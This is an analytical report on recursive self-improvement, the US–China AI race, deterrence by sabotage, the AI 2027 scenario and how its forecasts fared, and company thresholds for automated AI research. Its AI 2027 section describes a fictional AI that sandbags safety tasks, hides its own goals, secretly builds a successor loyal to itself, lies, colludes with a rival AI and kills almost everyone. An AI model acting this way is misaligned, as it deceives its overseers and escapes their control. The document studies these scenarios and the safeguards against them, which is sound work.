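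Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead for the sake of safety. In his view, a country two years ahead could stop for six months during the intelligence explosion to check its systems, or move much of its computing power to safety research, while a country only two months ahead would almost certainly keep racing. He thought a treaty was "fanciful" because either side could gain so much by secretly breaking it. He argued that the United States should win first and then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

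In *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), Axios called the 165-page work a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley but warned that it relied on a lot of speculation. By then Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. A Lawfare article noted that he was raising millions of dollars for a fund based on the same thesis, so he stood to gain if others believed it.

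### What a lead in months is worth

Amadori and colleagues write that, in the believers' view, progress compounds exponentially and any gap between the leader and the rest "could only grow over time". Exponential growth alone doesn't have this effect, because a rival that follows the same path six months later stays six months behind. The leader's advantage in capability at any moment depends on how long capability takes to double.

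| Doubling time | 2-month lead | 6-month lead | 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 4 times | 256 times |
| 1 month | 4 times | 64 times | 17 million times |

The ratio stays constant as long as the doubling time does. The argument therefore depends on the accelerating case of the growth model, in which the ratio rises, and the acceleration must be large.

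Aschenbrenner's figures imply that a six-month lead would give a much larger advantage during an intelligence explosion than before it. He estimates that before the explosion algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a developer six months ahead would have algorithms 1.8 times as efficient as its rival's. During the explosion, efficiency would double about every 22 days, and the same lead would make the developer's algorithms 316 times as efficient.

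But the rival would have an intelligence explosion too. Suppose it starts six months after the leader's and runs at the same speed, and that each country returns to the old rate of progress after its 100,000-fold gain. The leader's advantage grows from a factor of 1.8 to 316 in the first six months, stays there for another six, then falls back to 1.8 by eighteen months after the leader's explosion began. It exceeds a factor of 100 for less than nine months. If growth never slowed, the leader would keep its factor of 316, but no physical process grows at that rate for long. A leader that spent that time only on more research would end with about the same lead it had at the start. To make the larger lead permanent, it would have to use that time to stop the rival by force, by threats or by taking control of something the rival needs.

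Whether a lead is decisive depends as much on how the leader uses it as on how large it is. Aschenbrenner recognises this in his plan to offer China a deal, but he doesn't say what the United States would do if China refused and waited for its own intelligence explosion.

### The case for chip controls

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the prospect of RSI to defend American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that came close to the best American models on some tasks at a lower cost, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they mattered more than ever.

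Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, both countries would have such systems; otherwise, only the United States and its allies would, at least for a time. He said it was unclear whether the American monopoly would last, but thought it possible that RSI would prolong it. Because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

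Most of the essay's case does not depend on that step. Amodei also argued that if the two countries had equally good AI, China might put more of its talent and money into military uses and so take the lead in other ways. That alone would make a delay of a few years worthwhile. RSI could turn a few years' advantage into a lasting one. Washington had already introduced the first of these controls in 2022, so RSI did not bring about the policy.

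Chip controls do strengthen the decisive-lead argument in one respect, because a rival short of chips no longer follows the same growth path. In the growth model, fewer chips mean less research labour. If λ, the returns to research effort, were one half, a country with a tenth of the chips would take about three times as long to complete each doubling. Its lag in months would grow with every doubling, even if progress were slowing for everyone. This effect does not depend on an explosion, but it lasts only as long as the chip shortage.

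Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued the opposite, that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to get more out of the chips they had. Amodei did not think scarcity explained DeepSeek's success. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, within a factor of two or three of what he guessed the major American developers had. He added that developers use efficiency gains to train better models rather than to save money, so more efficient methods make each chip more valuable.

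Amodei's second point is a reply to anyone who thinks that efficient methods make chips unimportant. The first is awkward for his own side, because if DeepSeek did not have far fewer chips than its American rivals, its record could not show whether a severe shortage would hold China back. Amodei expected that it would, arguing that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but not a hundred billion dollars' worth.

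Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, but Amodei denied wanting export controls to avoid competition. The argument did not prevail in Washington. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), a review of Aschenbrenner's predictions, counts looser export controls and commercial deals among the departures from the security response Aschenbrenner had expected.

### Whether a lead would leak

A leader also has to keep its advances to itself. The economist Parker Whitfill doubted that a developer could do so while selling its products. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. If OpenAI then sells access to GPT-8, a competitor can use it to build GPT-9. The competitor would be ahead and would have spent far less, because it never had to develop the earlier models. OpenAI could forbid customers to do this, but Whitfill asked whether anyone had shown that such a ban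 would work, legally or technically.

OpenAI would most likely avoid this problem by keeping GPT-8 for its own researchers and selling something weaker or narrower. It could also limit how much any customer uses the model, which would help if automated research takes an enormous amount of computing power. With either measure, OpenAI would lose some of the revenue that pays for its chips, and a competitor that sells its best model may grow faster. Whitfill's objection is therefore stronger against a company that must finance the race from sales than against a government project, which has no customers.

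Neither kind of project is safe from theft. Aschenbrenner thought security at American companies was so poor that China could easily steal their methods, and that a person could explain the essential recipe in "a one-hour call". China could also steal the trained model. With a copy of the automated researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion and, if it took fewer precautions, might finish first.

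By Aschenbrenner's figures, theft would undo almost all of the advantage that the leader gains from acceleration. A rival running a stolen copy one month out of date would be behind by a factor of 2.6 instead of 316. If the United States raced ahead with poor security, its research would benefit its rival as well, so Aschenbrenner wanted the laboratories secured before anything else. Better security would also be worthwhile even if an intelligence explosion never comes.

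### From capability to power

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence that a technological lead can decide a conflict is the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition had no more troops than Iraq, but it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and, by his figures, 20,000 to 50,000 dead. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years and believes a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great an advantage.

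The comparison leaves out the work of producing weapons. The coalition fought with weapons that had already been built and that soldiers had trained to use. A country with a new superintelligence would start with designs and need materials, factories and tests to turn them into interceptors or drones. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build such things in vast numbers, but the robots would have to be built first. His quicker routes to power, such as superhuman hacking, small swarms of drones and biological weapons, need less industry and are more plausible with a lead of months. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow it down.

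Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could find hidden submarines and stop incoming missiles well enough to defeat even a nuclear power, and he points to an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99 per cent of 300 missiles. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the 1 per cent that got through would have caused three nuclear explosions. To disarm a nuclear rival, the leading country would need a much lower failure rate from weapons it had never used in war. If it doubted them at all, it might not dare to act during the few months when its advantage was greatest.

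This argument assumes that the leader can control its own superintelligence. According to Amadori and colleagues, this assumption separates people who expect the first builder to dominate the world from people who expect humanity to lose control and die out. Aschenbrenner agrees that control is unsolved, and he wants a long lead partly to have time to solve it. But if a country is six months ahead and pauses for six months to work on control, it may have a safer system at the end, but it will have lost the advantage that was supposed to decide the contest.

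### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme to develop AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The recommendation was not binding on the government.

The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such a programme assumes rivals would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of an uncontrolled AI, when they could act to prevent it. An open bid for dominance would invite them to act. The programme would also be hard to keep secret. Aschenbrenner expects the largest computing cluster to draw 100 gigawatts of electricity, and no government could hide a project of that size in the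 desert.

The history of the atomic bomb also suggests that a lead won by racing may not last. The United States built the bomb first and was the only country to have one for four years. It did not use that monopoly to stop the Soviet programme, which had spies inside the Manhattan Project and tested its own bomb in 1949.

The recommendation came five months after *Situational Awareness*, which predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The timing and the resemblance make Aschenbrenner's influence plausible, but documenting it would take something like a citation, testimony at a hearing or a commissioner's own account. Americans have compared many technological contests to the Manhattan Project, and a commission whose subject is China had its own reasons to favour a race. The recommendation is not clear evidence of belief in RSI either, since somebody who regarded AGI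 as merely a very valuable technology could have supported it. In Dubach's assessment, by May 2026 Aschenbrenner's predictions about computing and infrastructure had substantial support, while the political reordering he proposed was mostly unfulfilled or had reversed.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Aschenbrenner mentions in a footnote that countries falling behind would have a "big incentive to try to disable the enemy superintelligence clusters" before the leader's advantage became permanent. He treats this as one more danger of a close race, while Hendrycks and colleagues base a strategy on that incentive.

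Hendrycks and colleagues describe how countries might deter each other from starting an "intelligence recursion", a project in which AI does AI research without people. If one country's project succeeds, that country may dominate everyone else, and if it goes wrong, an uncontrolled AI may harm everyone. A rival has reason to sabotage the project in either case, and each country, knowing this, has reason not to begin. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

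A state would start by threatening covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, the bombing of data centres or the power stations that supply them. If the threats work, nobody has to carry them out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as having an advantage over racing, because each side slows the other down instead of speeding itself up.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, finds it unclear whether Hendrycks and colleagues are predicting that states will behave this way or recommending that they should. As a prediction about motives, the claim has some historical support. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that states attack projects they fear, but they are poor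 evidence for a stable balance. In each case one side attacked and the other continued its programme, and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons.

A nuclear power can promise to retaliate after an attack that everybody knows has happened, but a state relying on MAIM must recognise a dangerous project in time to act before its rival succeeds. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the common assumption that great powers will be able to identify the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

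Recursive self-improvement makes a rival's progress even harder to monitor. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not the work its chips are doing, and a company can switch from serving customers to automated research without putting up a new building. DeepSeek's chip supply was uncertain although many people were trying to understand the company. Amodei, who runs one of its leading competitors, told interviewers that it had 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. He later corrected this to a mixture of three types, but that was also an unconfirmed report.

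Speed adds to the difficulty. If a government needed three months to notice a project, confirm its purpose and attack, a project moving at Aschenbrenner's pace would become about 18 times as efficient in the meantime. The government could act earlier, at the first signs of automated research, but ordinary AI companies would show those signs too. If it watched ten foreign projects and had a 5 per cent chance each year of mistaking each one for a bid for dominance, it would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a year. Each false alarm could end in an attack on a nuclear power.

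MIRI's *Refining MAIM* raises the same concern about red lines that nobody can define or monitor, and adds that sabotage may not work. Destroying a data centre delays a project, but the developers still have their knowledge and perhaps a copy of the model elsewhere. Deterrence could also weaken over time. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if projects become well protected against hacking and covert sabotage, missile strikes will be the only threat left. A state would then have to choose between letting its rival go ahead and starting a war.

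Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, starting from the claim that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states would threaten any project they *perceived* as an imminent threat to their survival, and that the task is to add measures that make this impulse stabilising. On this view, fear is enough to create deterrence, even without an agreed and visible threshold.

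That is a good answer to the claim that states would do nothing without a clear red line. It deals less well with mistakes, since a government acting on its perceptions can attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes greater transparency and inspections as a remedy, so that each side could check what the other's data centres are doing. But the two governments would have to negotiate access to their most valuable facilities while each suspected the other of seeking a decisive lead, and Aschenbrenner dismissed a treaty because of this same suspicion.

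## AI 2027: a month-by-month scenario and how it was used

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), published ten months after *Situational Awareness*, is a dated scenario about the race to automate AI research. It follows a fictional American company that automates its own research until people either lose control of the resulting AI or narrowly keep it. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on governance at OpenAI. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he wrote detailed internal reports for the company on how the race for AGI might unfold, and left in 2024 because he thought it was acting recklessly. He then founded a research group, the AI Futures Project. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander.

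### From automated coding to superintelligence

The company in the story, OpenBrain, trains its AI systems mainly to help with AI research. AI 2027 measures the effect with a progress multiplier, which compares the speed of algorithmic progress with AI to its speed without AI. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Because the multiplier includes time spent waiting for experiments, it is much lower than the speed-up in writing code.

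| Date in the story | Stage | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 handles well-defined coding tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any human | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute usefully | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI can do all the mental work of AI research | 25 |
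| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic research still goes only four times as fast as it would without AI, because experiments use up computing power and Agent-3 is poor at judging which ones are worth running. This multiplier climbs steeply once AI acquires that judgement. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to extra computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate. The tenfold multiplier in June therefore makes AI improve about five times as fast overall.

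If each multiplier holds until the next one, OpenBrain makes 10 months of algorithmic progress in the first quarter of 2027, 18 months in the second and about seven years in the third. An official briefed every quarter would have had two fairly calm briefings before the third. By December, OpenBrain has a system far better than the best human at every mental task.

Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, but China's leading company, DeepCent, has less computing power than OpenBrain and cannot keep up. In August DeepCent is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 compared with OpenBrain's 25.

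### The committee's vote

By September, Agent-4 has goals that differ from OpenBrain's and is secretly working on a successor that will serve it. OpenBrain's researchers find only circumstantial evidence of this. For example, Agent-4 gets better at some safety tasks when they add random noise to it, which suggests that it had been underperforming on purpose. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using the system while DeepCent is two months behind.

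In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which gains the trust of the company and then of the government. *AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The American and Chinese systems later make a secret deal under cover of a peace treaty, and in 2030 the AI they design together kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

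In the slowdown ending, two members vote differently and the committee decides 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from communicating freely, catches them telling contradictory lies and shuts the system down. Its replacement reasons in English that people can read, but makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. OpenBrain loses its lead. The President then uses emergency powers to close five competitors' projects and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. With the extra computing power, OpenBrain builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee.

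In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said he and his co-authors had looked for a good ending in which the safety problem took longer than two or three months to solve. They had trouble writing anything realistic because each attempt needed geopolitical assumptions that they found hard to make. This failure is at least as informative for planners as the scenario's endings, because a company that intends to race until it sees warning signs and then slow down is betting that it can fix the problem before its lead runs out.

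### How the authors wrote it

Lifland wrote most of the first draft in early 2024. The group wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them engaging.

The AI 2027 team also published forecasts of computing power, AI goals, security, timelines and takeoff speed. Lifland told AXRP that only some of this work came before the story. The computing forecast came early, and the team copied it into the story. For the AI's goals, they listed several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely, to which he recalled giving perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. The timelines and takeoff forecasts mostly came later, when moving the story by a year would have taken a lot of rewriting,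 so in them the team mainly explained reasoning it had already used. The year 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the drafting began.

His median had changed by publication, and Lifland's had always been later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists both men's medians for AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

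| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

The authors defend the title by saying that 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one. A modal year can still be unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, with smaller chances after that. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029, but there is an 80 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive in 2027.

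When the group published a new model, the *Guardian* and other newspapers compared the old mode with the new medians. As AI Futures Project complained, this made the authors' change of mind look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved by less than three years. But the authors conceded that they had not reported their old medians prominently, and a reader who saw only the title would not have guessed that either median was later than 2027. Alexander was more candid in *Introducing AI 2027*, his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, whose subtitle said the year might be 2028.

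### The probability of a detailed story

Each detail in a scenario is another chance for it to be wrong. If a scenario has five independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is 33 per cent (0.8⁵). With ten such steps, the chance falls to 11 per cent.

The steps in *AI 2027* are not independent. If AI automates coding early, it is more likely to automate research early as well. For example, if the first of five steps has an 80 per cent chance, and each later step has a 95 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 65 per cent chance. But a story can't be more likely than its least likely step, even when the steps are correlated. In the race ending, that step is the AI systems having the exact goals that *AI 2027* gives them, which limits the chance of the ending, in all its details, to at most 20 per cent.

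A scenario that follows the most likely event each month will be unusually quiet. On the AXRP podcast, Lifland gave the example of a 3 per cent chance each month of something extraordinary. A writer who always picks the likelier outcome would never include such an event, yet the chance of at least one in three years is 67 per cent. Lifland thought *AI 2027* probably had too few strange events, although adding more would have given critics easier targets.

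A planner seldom needs the whole story to come true. Protecting a model against theft is worthwhile if somebody tries to steal it, whether in February 2027 or two years later, and whatever the model's goals. The chance of a theft is what matters for that decision, and it is much higher than the chance of the full story. Writing a continuous story also requires connecting events that specialists usually study separately. In *AI 2027*, poor security lets China catch up, and the narrow gap then makes the committee reluctant to stop. A list of risks could include both problems without showing that the first makes the second worse.

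"AI 2027" compares its scenario to the American military's war games over Taiwan. The comparison is fair as long as planners work through many scenarios. A ministry that prepared only for this one would be ready for an American company with one close Chinese rival, but poorly prepared for four equally capable American companies.

### The dispute over the timelines model

The blogger titotal made the main technical criticism in mid-2025. It was aimed at the model used to forecast a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply. The model relied heavily on METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, and allowed that each doubling of this length might take less time than the last.

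That assumption can largely determine the result. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Ten doublings take 26 months, twenty take 35, and the total never exceeds 40, however many doublings are needed. Raising the target from ten doublings to twenty makes it a thousand times harder but delays it by only nine months. If every doubling took four months, the same change would add 40 months. A forecaster who assumes acceleration will get an early date from almost any starting point, so the evidence for acceleration has to be strong.

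The authors conceded that a graph they had circulated did not represent the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027. They withdrew one of their arguments for acceleration, about the difference between public and internal models, and accepted that one of their benchmarks might not belong in the model. In July 2025 they announced revisions that moved the median a year and a half later, but they still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

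Because of the error in the graph, a reader relying on it in early 2026 would have thought AI progress was about a third slower than the scenario predicted, when by METR's measurements it was about on schedule. Measured progress was running at 1.04 times the pace of a correctly drawn curve and 0.66 times the pace of the published one.

Fixing the model changed little in *AI 2027* itself, because the date had not come from the model. For the same reason, the model had never given the date much independent support, and readers who trusted the story because of its mathematics were relying more than they realised on Kokotajlo's judgement.

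The group has since replaced the model. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and estimated that it would have to reach about 20 for AI to replace the engineers altogether. He assumed that the uplift minus one doubles every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the replacement of the engineers in spring 2028.

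This method has a clearer target, but its starting value is uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in a survey. METR's study of developers found 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the result by about a year.

### How the forecast has fared

AI Futures Project's first systematic check of the scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. The scenario's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At the slower pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would begin around the end of 2027 and reach superintelligence in mid-2029. Because the group also expected slower growth in computing power and research staff, it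 moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The group got the 65 per cent figure by averaging its results by category, because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. A simple average of all 15 gives 75 per cent. AI 2027 predicted that AI would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

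AI 2027 also projected that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but its authors later estimated the real lead among American companies at two months or less. This error matters to the plot because OpenBrain can slow down without losing its lead only when no American competitor is close behind. A real company that stopped for three months might be overtaken by another American company.

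The lowest score, only 17 per cent, was for the speed-up in AI research, the part of the story closest to RSI. One of the graders explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that the authors had mostly changed their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the story began, and had changed their estimate of how fast that help was growing much less. They had therefore misjudged the starting point of their most important variable.

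The group raised its overall figure to about 75 per cent in July 2026, and to a range of 70 to 90 per cent in August. Some of the increase may not reflect faster progress. For the August grading, the group removed its predictions for benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, so the miss on SWE-bench no longer counted. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also judged the chapter "China Wakes Up" a miss. In that chapter, the Chinese leadership merges the country's AI projects in stages from mid-2026 and builds a giant protected data centre. The authors thought they would have heard of such a programme if it existed.

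In November the group brought its forecast forward sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relied on a new METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The group estimated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. By this they meant, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than keep the best human team in the world without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

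This is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, with AI responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, AI would be speeding up progress by about a quarter. The scenario reaches that level in early 2026, when AI makes algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster and, because algorithms account for half of all progress, overall progress 25 per cent faster. METR's range therefore allows reality to be well behind the scenario or well ahead of it. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that these would change the main conclusion.

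A planner who followed every update would have relaxed in January 2026 and hurried again in November. The scenario's order of events has been much more stable than its dates, which is a reason to tie safeguards to what AI can do rather than to a year. The forecasts have also become harder to test because, since August 2026, the group has forecast what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. That helps someone deciding whether to slow down, but if companies do slow down and the predicted events don't happen in 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was right.

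### Readers and decisions

Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read the scenario. By the tests for influence on a decision, this is only a mention, because he did not connect the scenario with anything he had done or planned to do. Government policy also differed from the scenario, since the White House loosened the chip controls that its counterpart in *AI 2027* tightens as AI advances.

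The exercises are no better as evidence of official planning. The authors used them to write the story, so they show how the authors reached their conclusions, not whether any government adopted them. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, recommended the scenario as a way to notice important questions, which endorses its method rather than its dates. Press coverage has also carried the general idea to people in defence. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), published in the trade publication Defense One in November 2026, said that superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year. But officers could read both the article and the scenario without changing their plans.

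The scenario's effect on forecasting is easier to document. In August 2026 Kokotajlo recorded that he had moved his date for automated coding one month earlier because of how the story compared with reality. Others turned the story's milestones into a series of public forecasting questions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), by a sceptic who thought the authors were "way off", predicted that AI would still not be meaningfully self-improving at the end of 2027. The authors had asked for such disagreement so that people could later judge who was right.

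### A warning against a race or an encouragement

*AI 2027* says it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". Its authors prefer slowing down to racing, but do not endorse many of the decisions in either ending. Taken at face value, the story is a warning. In the race ending, China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, the President refuses because America is winning, and within three years almost everyone is dead.

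Readers who expect companies to keep control of their systems could instead take the story as support for Aschenbrenner's case for racing, since in it China steals what it cannot build and the country with more chips prevails. The slowdown ending may even reassure them, because the United States pauses briefly, takes over its smaller companies' computing power, regains its lead and ends up with most of the resources in space.

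The rivalry could also be self-fulfilling. If American officials expect a Chinese crash programme and start their own to stay ahead, China gains a reason to start one. By August 2026, however, the authors had seen no sign of the Chinese programme that *AI 2027* describes. But a scenario without a rival would have made slowing down look much easier than it is likely to be. The authors had promised to set out their own recommendations separately, and in 2026 they followed the story with *AI 2040: Plan A*.

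In the same interview, Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. He had read AI 2027, in which a committee with the same fear keeps running a system that its own researchers want to stop. He might have given that answer without reading it, since the argument was common in Washington long before AI 2027 was published in April 2025.

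## Thresholds for automated AI research in company safety policies

The committee in *AI 2027* has to decide in the middle of a crisis whether to keep using the system that does its research. Companies write safety frameworks partly to make such decisions earlier and more calmly. A safety framework is a published policy that lists dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each and promises safeguards once a model reaches it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all contain thresholds for automated AI research. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to cross its own.

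### Davidson's talk at Anthropic

Tom Davidson, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a talk about a fast takeoff at Anthropic in September 2023, the month the company published its first safety framework. His scenario began with AI that could do all the mental work of an AI company's researchers. He guessed that about half of AI progress over the previous five years had come from software, by which he meant everything except extra computing power. He saw a real possibility that software would improve ten times faster with AI doing the research.

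According to the figures Davidson used, training algorithms had become about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Ten years of such gains in a single year would make them 10,000 times as efficient. He compared this to going from GPT-2 almost to GPT-4 in a year, but starting from AI that already matches the best human researchers.

Davidson then considered why this might not happen. One reason was that new ideas could become too hard to find. Suppose one AI researcher takes three months to write three papers, and the results let the company run two copies on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish them in two months and progress speeds up. If it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows down. The dividing line in the growth model is six papers, which would again take three months. Davidson's evidence, which came from image-recognition algorithms,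 suggested that the real world was very close to this line, slightly on the accelerating side.

Long training runs could also slow progress, but a company could train for one month instead of three and accept a 3,333-fold gain instead of a 10,000-fold one. Davidson thought the best objection was that experiments take weeks and use a lot of computing power. But he didn't find it decisive, because a huge AI workforce could catch bugs before an experiment began, stop failing runs early and learn more from each result.

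He advised AI companies to watch for early signs that AI was speeding up its own development. They could track the pace of software progress, test whether AI could complete hard research tasks alone, and use surveys and randomised trials to measure how much AI helped their staff. He wanted outside oversight and strong information security in place by the time these signs appeared.

Anthropic has since adopted much of what Davidson suggested in the talk. It has a threshold for the pace of progress, surveys its staff, and in 2026 let outsiders examine its data. The talk is good evidence that a developer heard the scenario in detail, along with things to measure, but weaker evidence that Davidson caused the later policy. Anyone who took the scenario seriously might have thought of the same measures, and Anthropic was telling investors that same year about leads that competitors could not close.

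### The three companies' definitions

Anthropic's current definition took effect in July 2026. It has two conditions, as Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the increase must plausibly come from AI automating the work, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

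The table compares this with OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

| Threshold | Definition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: dramatically accelerated progress | Progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | Anthropic assesses the danger in published Risk Reports; no promise to pause |
| OpenAI: High | AI helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Security that meets OpenAI's High standard |
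| OpenAI: Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Security against criminal gangs and insiders; a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
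| Google DeepMind: automation level 1 | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Security against most operations by states; the same safety review |

The same speedup could meet one company's threshold but not another's. If AI doubled a company's rate of progress, the company would meet Anthropic's definition. It would probably also meet DeepMind's lower one, although DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially". OpenAI's test of speed would require five times the original rate.

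Any threshold based on speed also gives a late warning. If OpenAI took three months to confirm that it was progressing five times as fast as in 2024, it would by then have made 15 months' worth of progress at the old pace. OpenAI's other criterion, a superhuman research agent, could give an earlier warning if the company could recognise such an agent.

Most of these safeguards protect models from theft. That makes sense if, as Aschenbrenner feared, a rival could steal an automated researcher and begin its own intelligence explosion. But security against theft would not help a company that was losing control of its own system or no longer understood what it was building. DeepMind's review of internal use and OpenAI's halt address that danger more directly. Internal use matters because an automated researcher does its work before the company releases anything.

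### How Anthropic's policy changed

In its September 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level, and promised to define ASL-4 by the time a model reached ASL-3.

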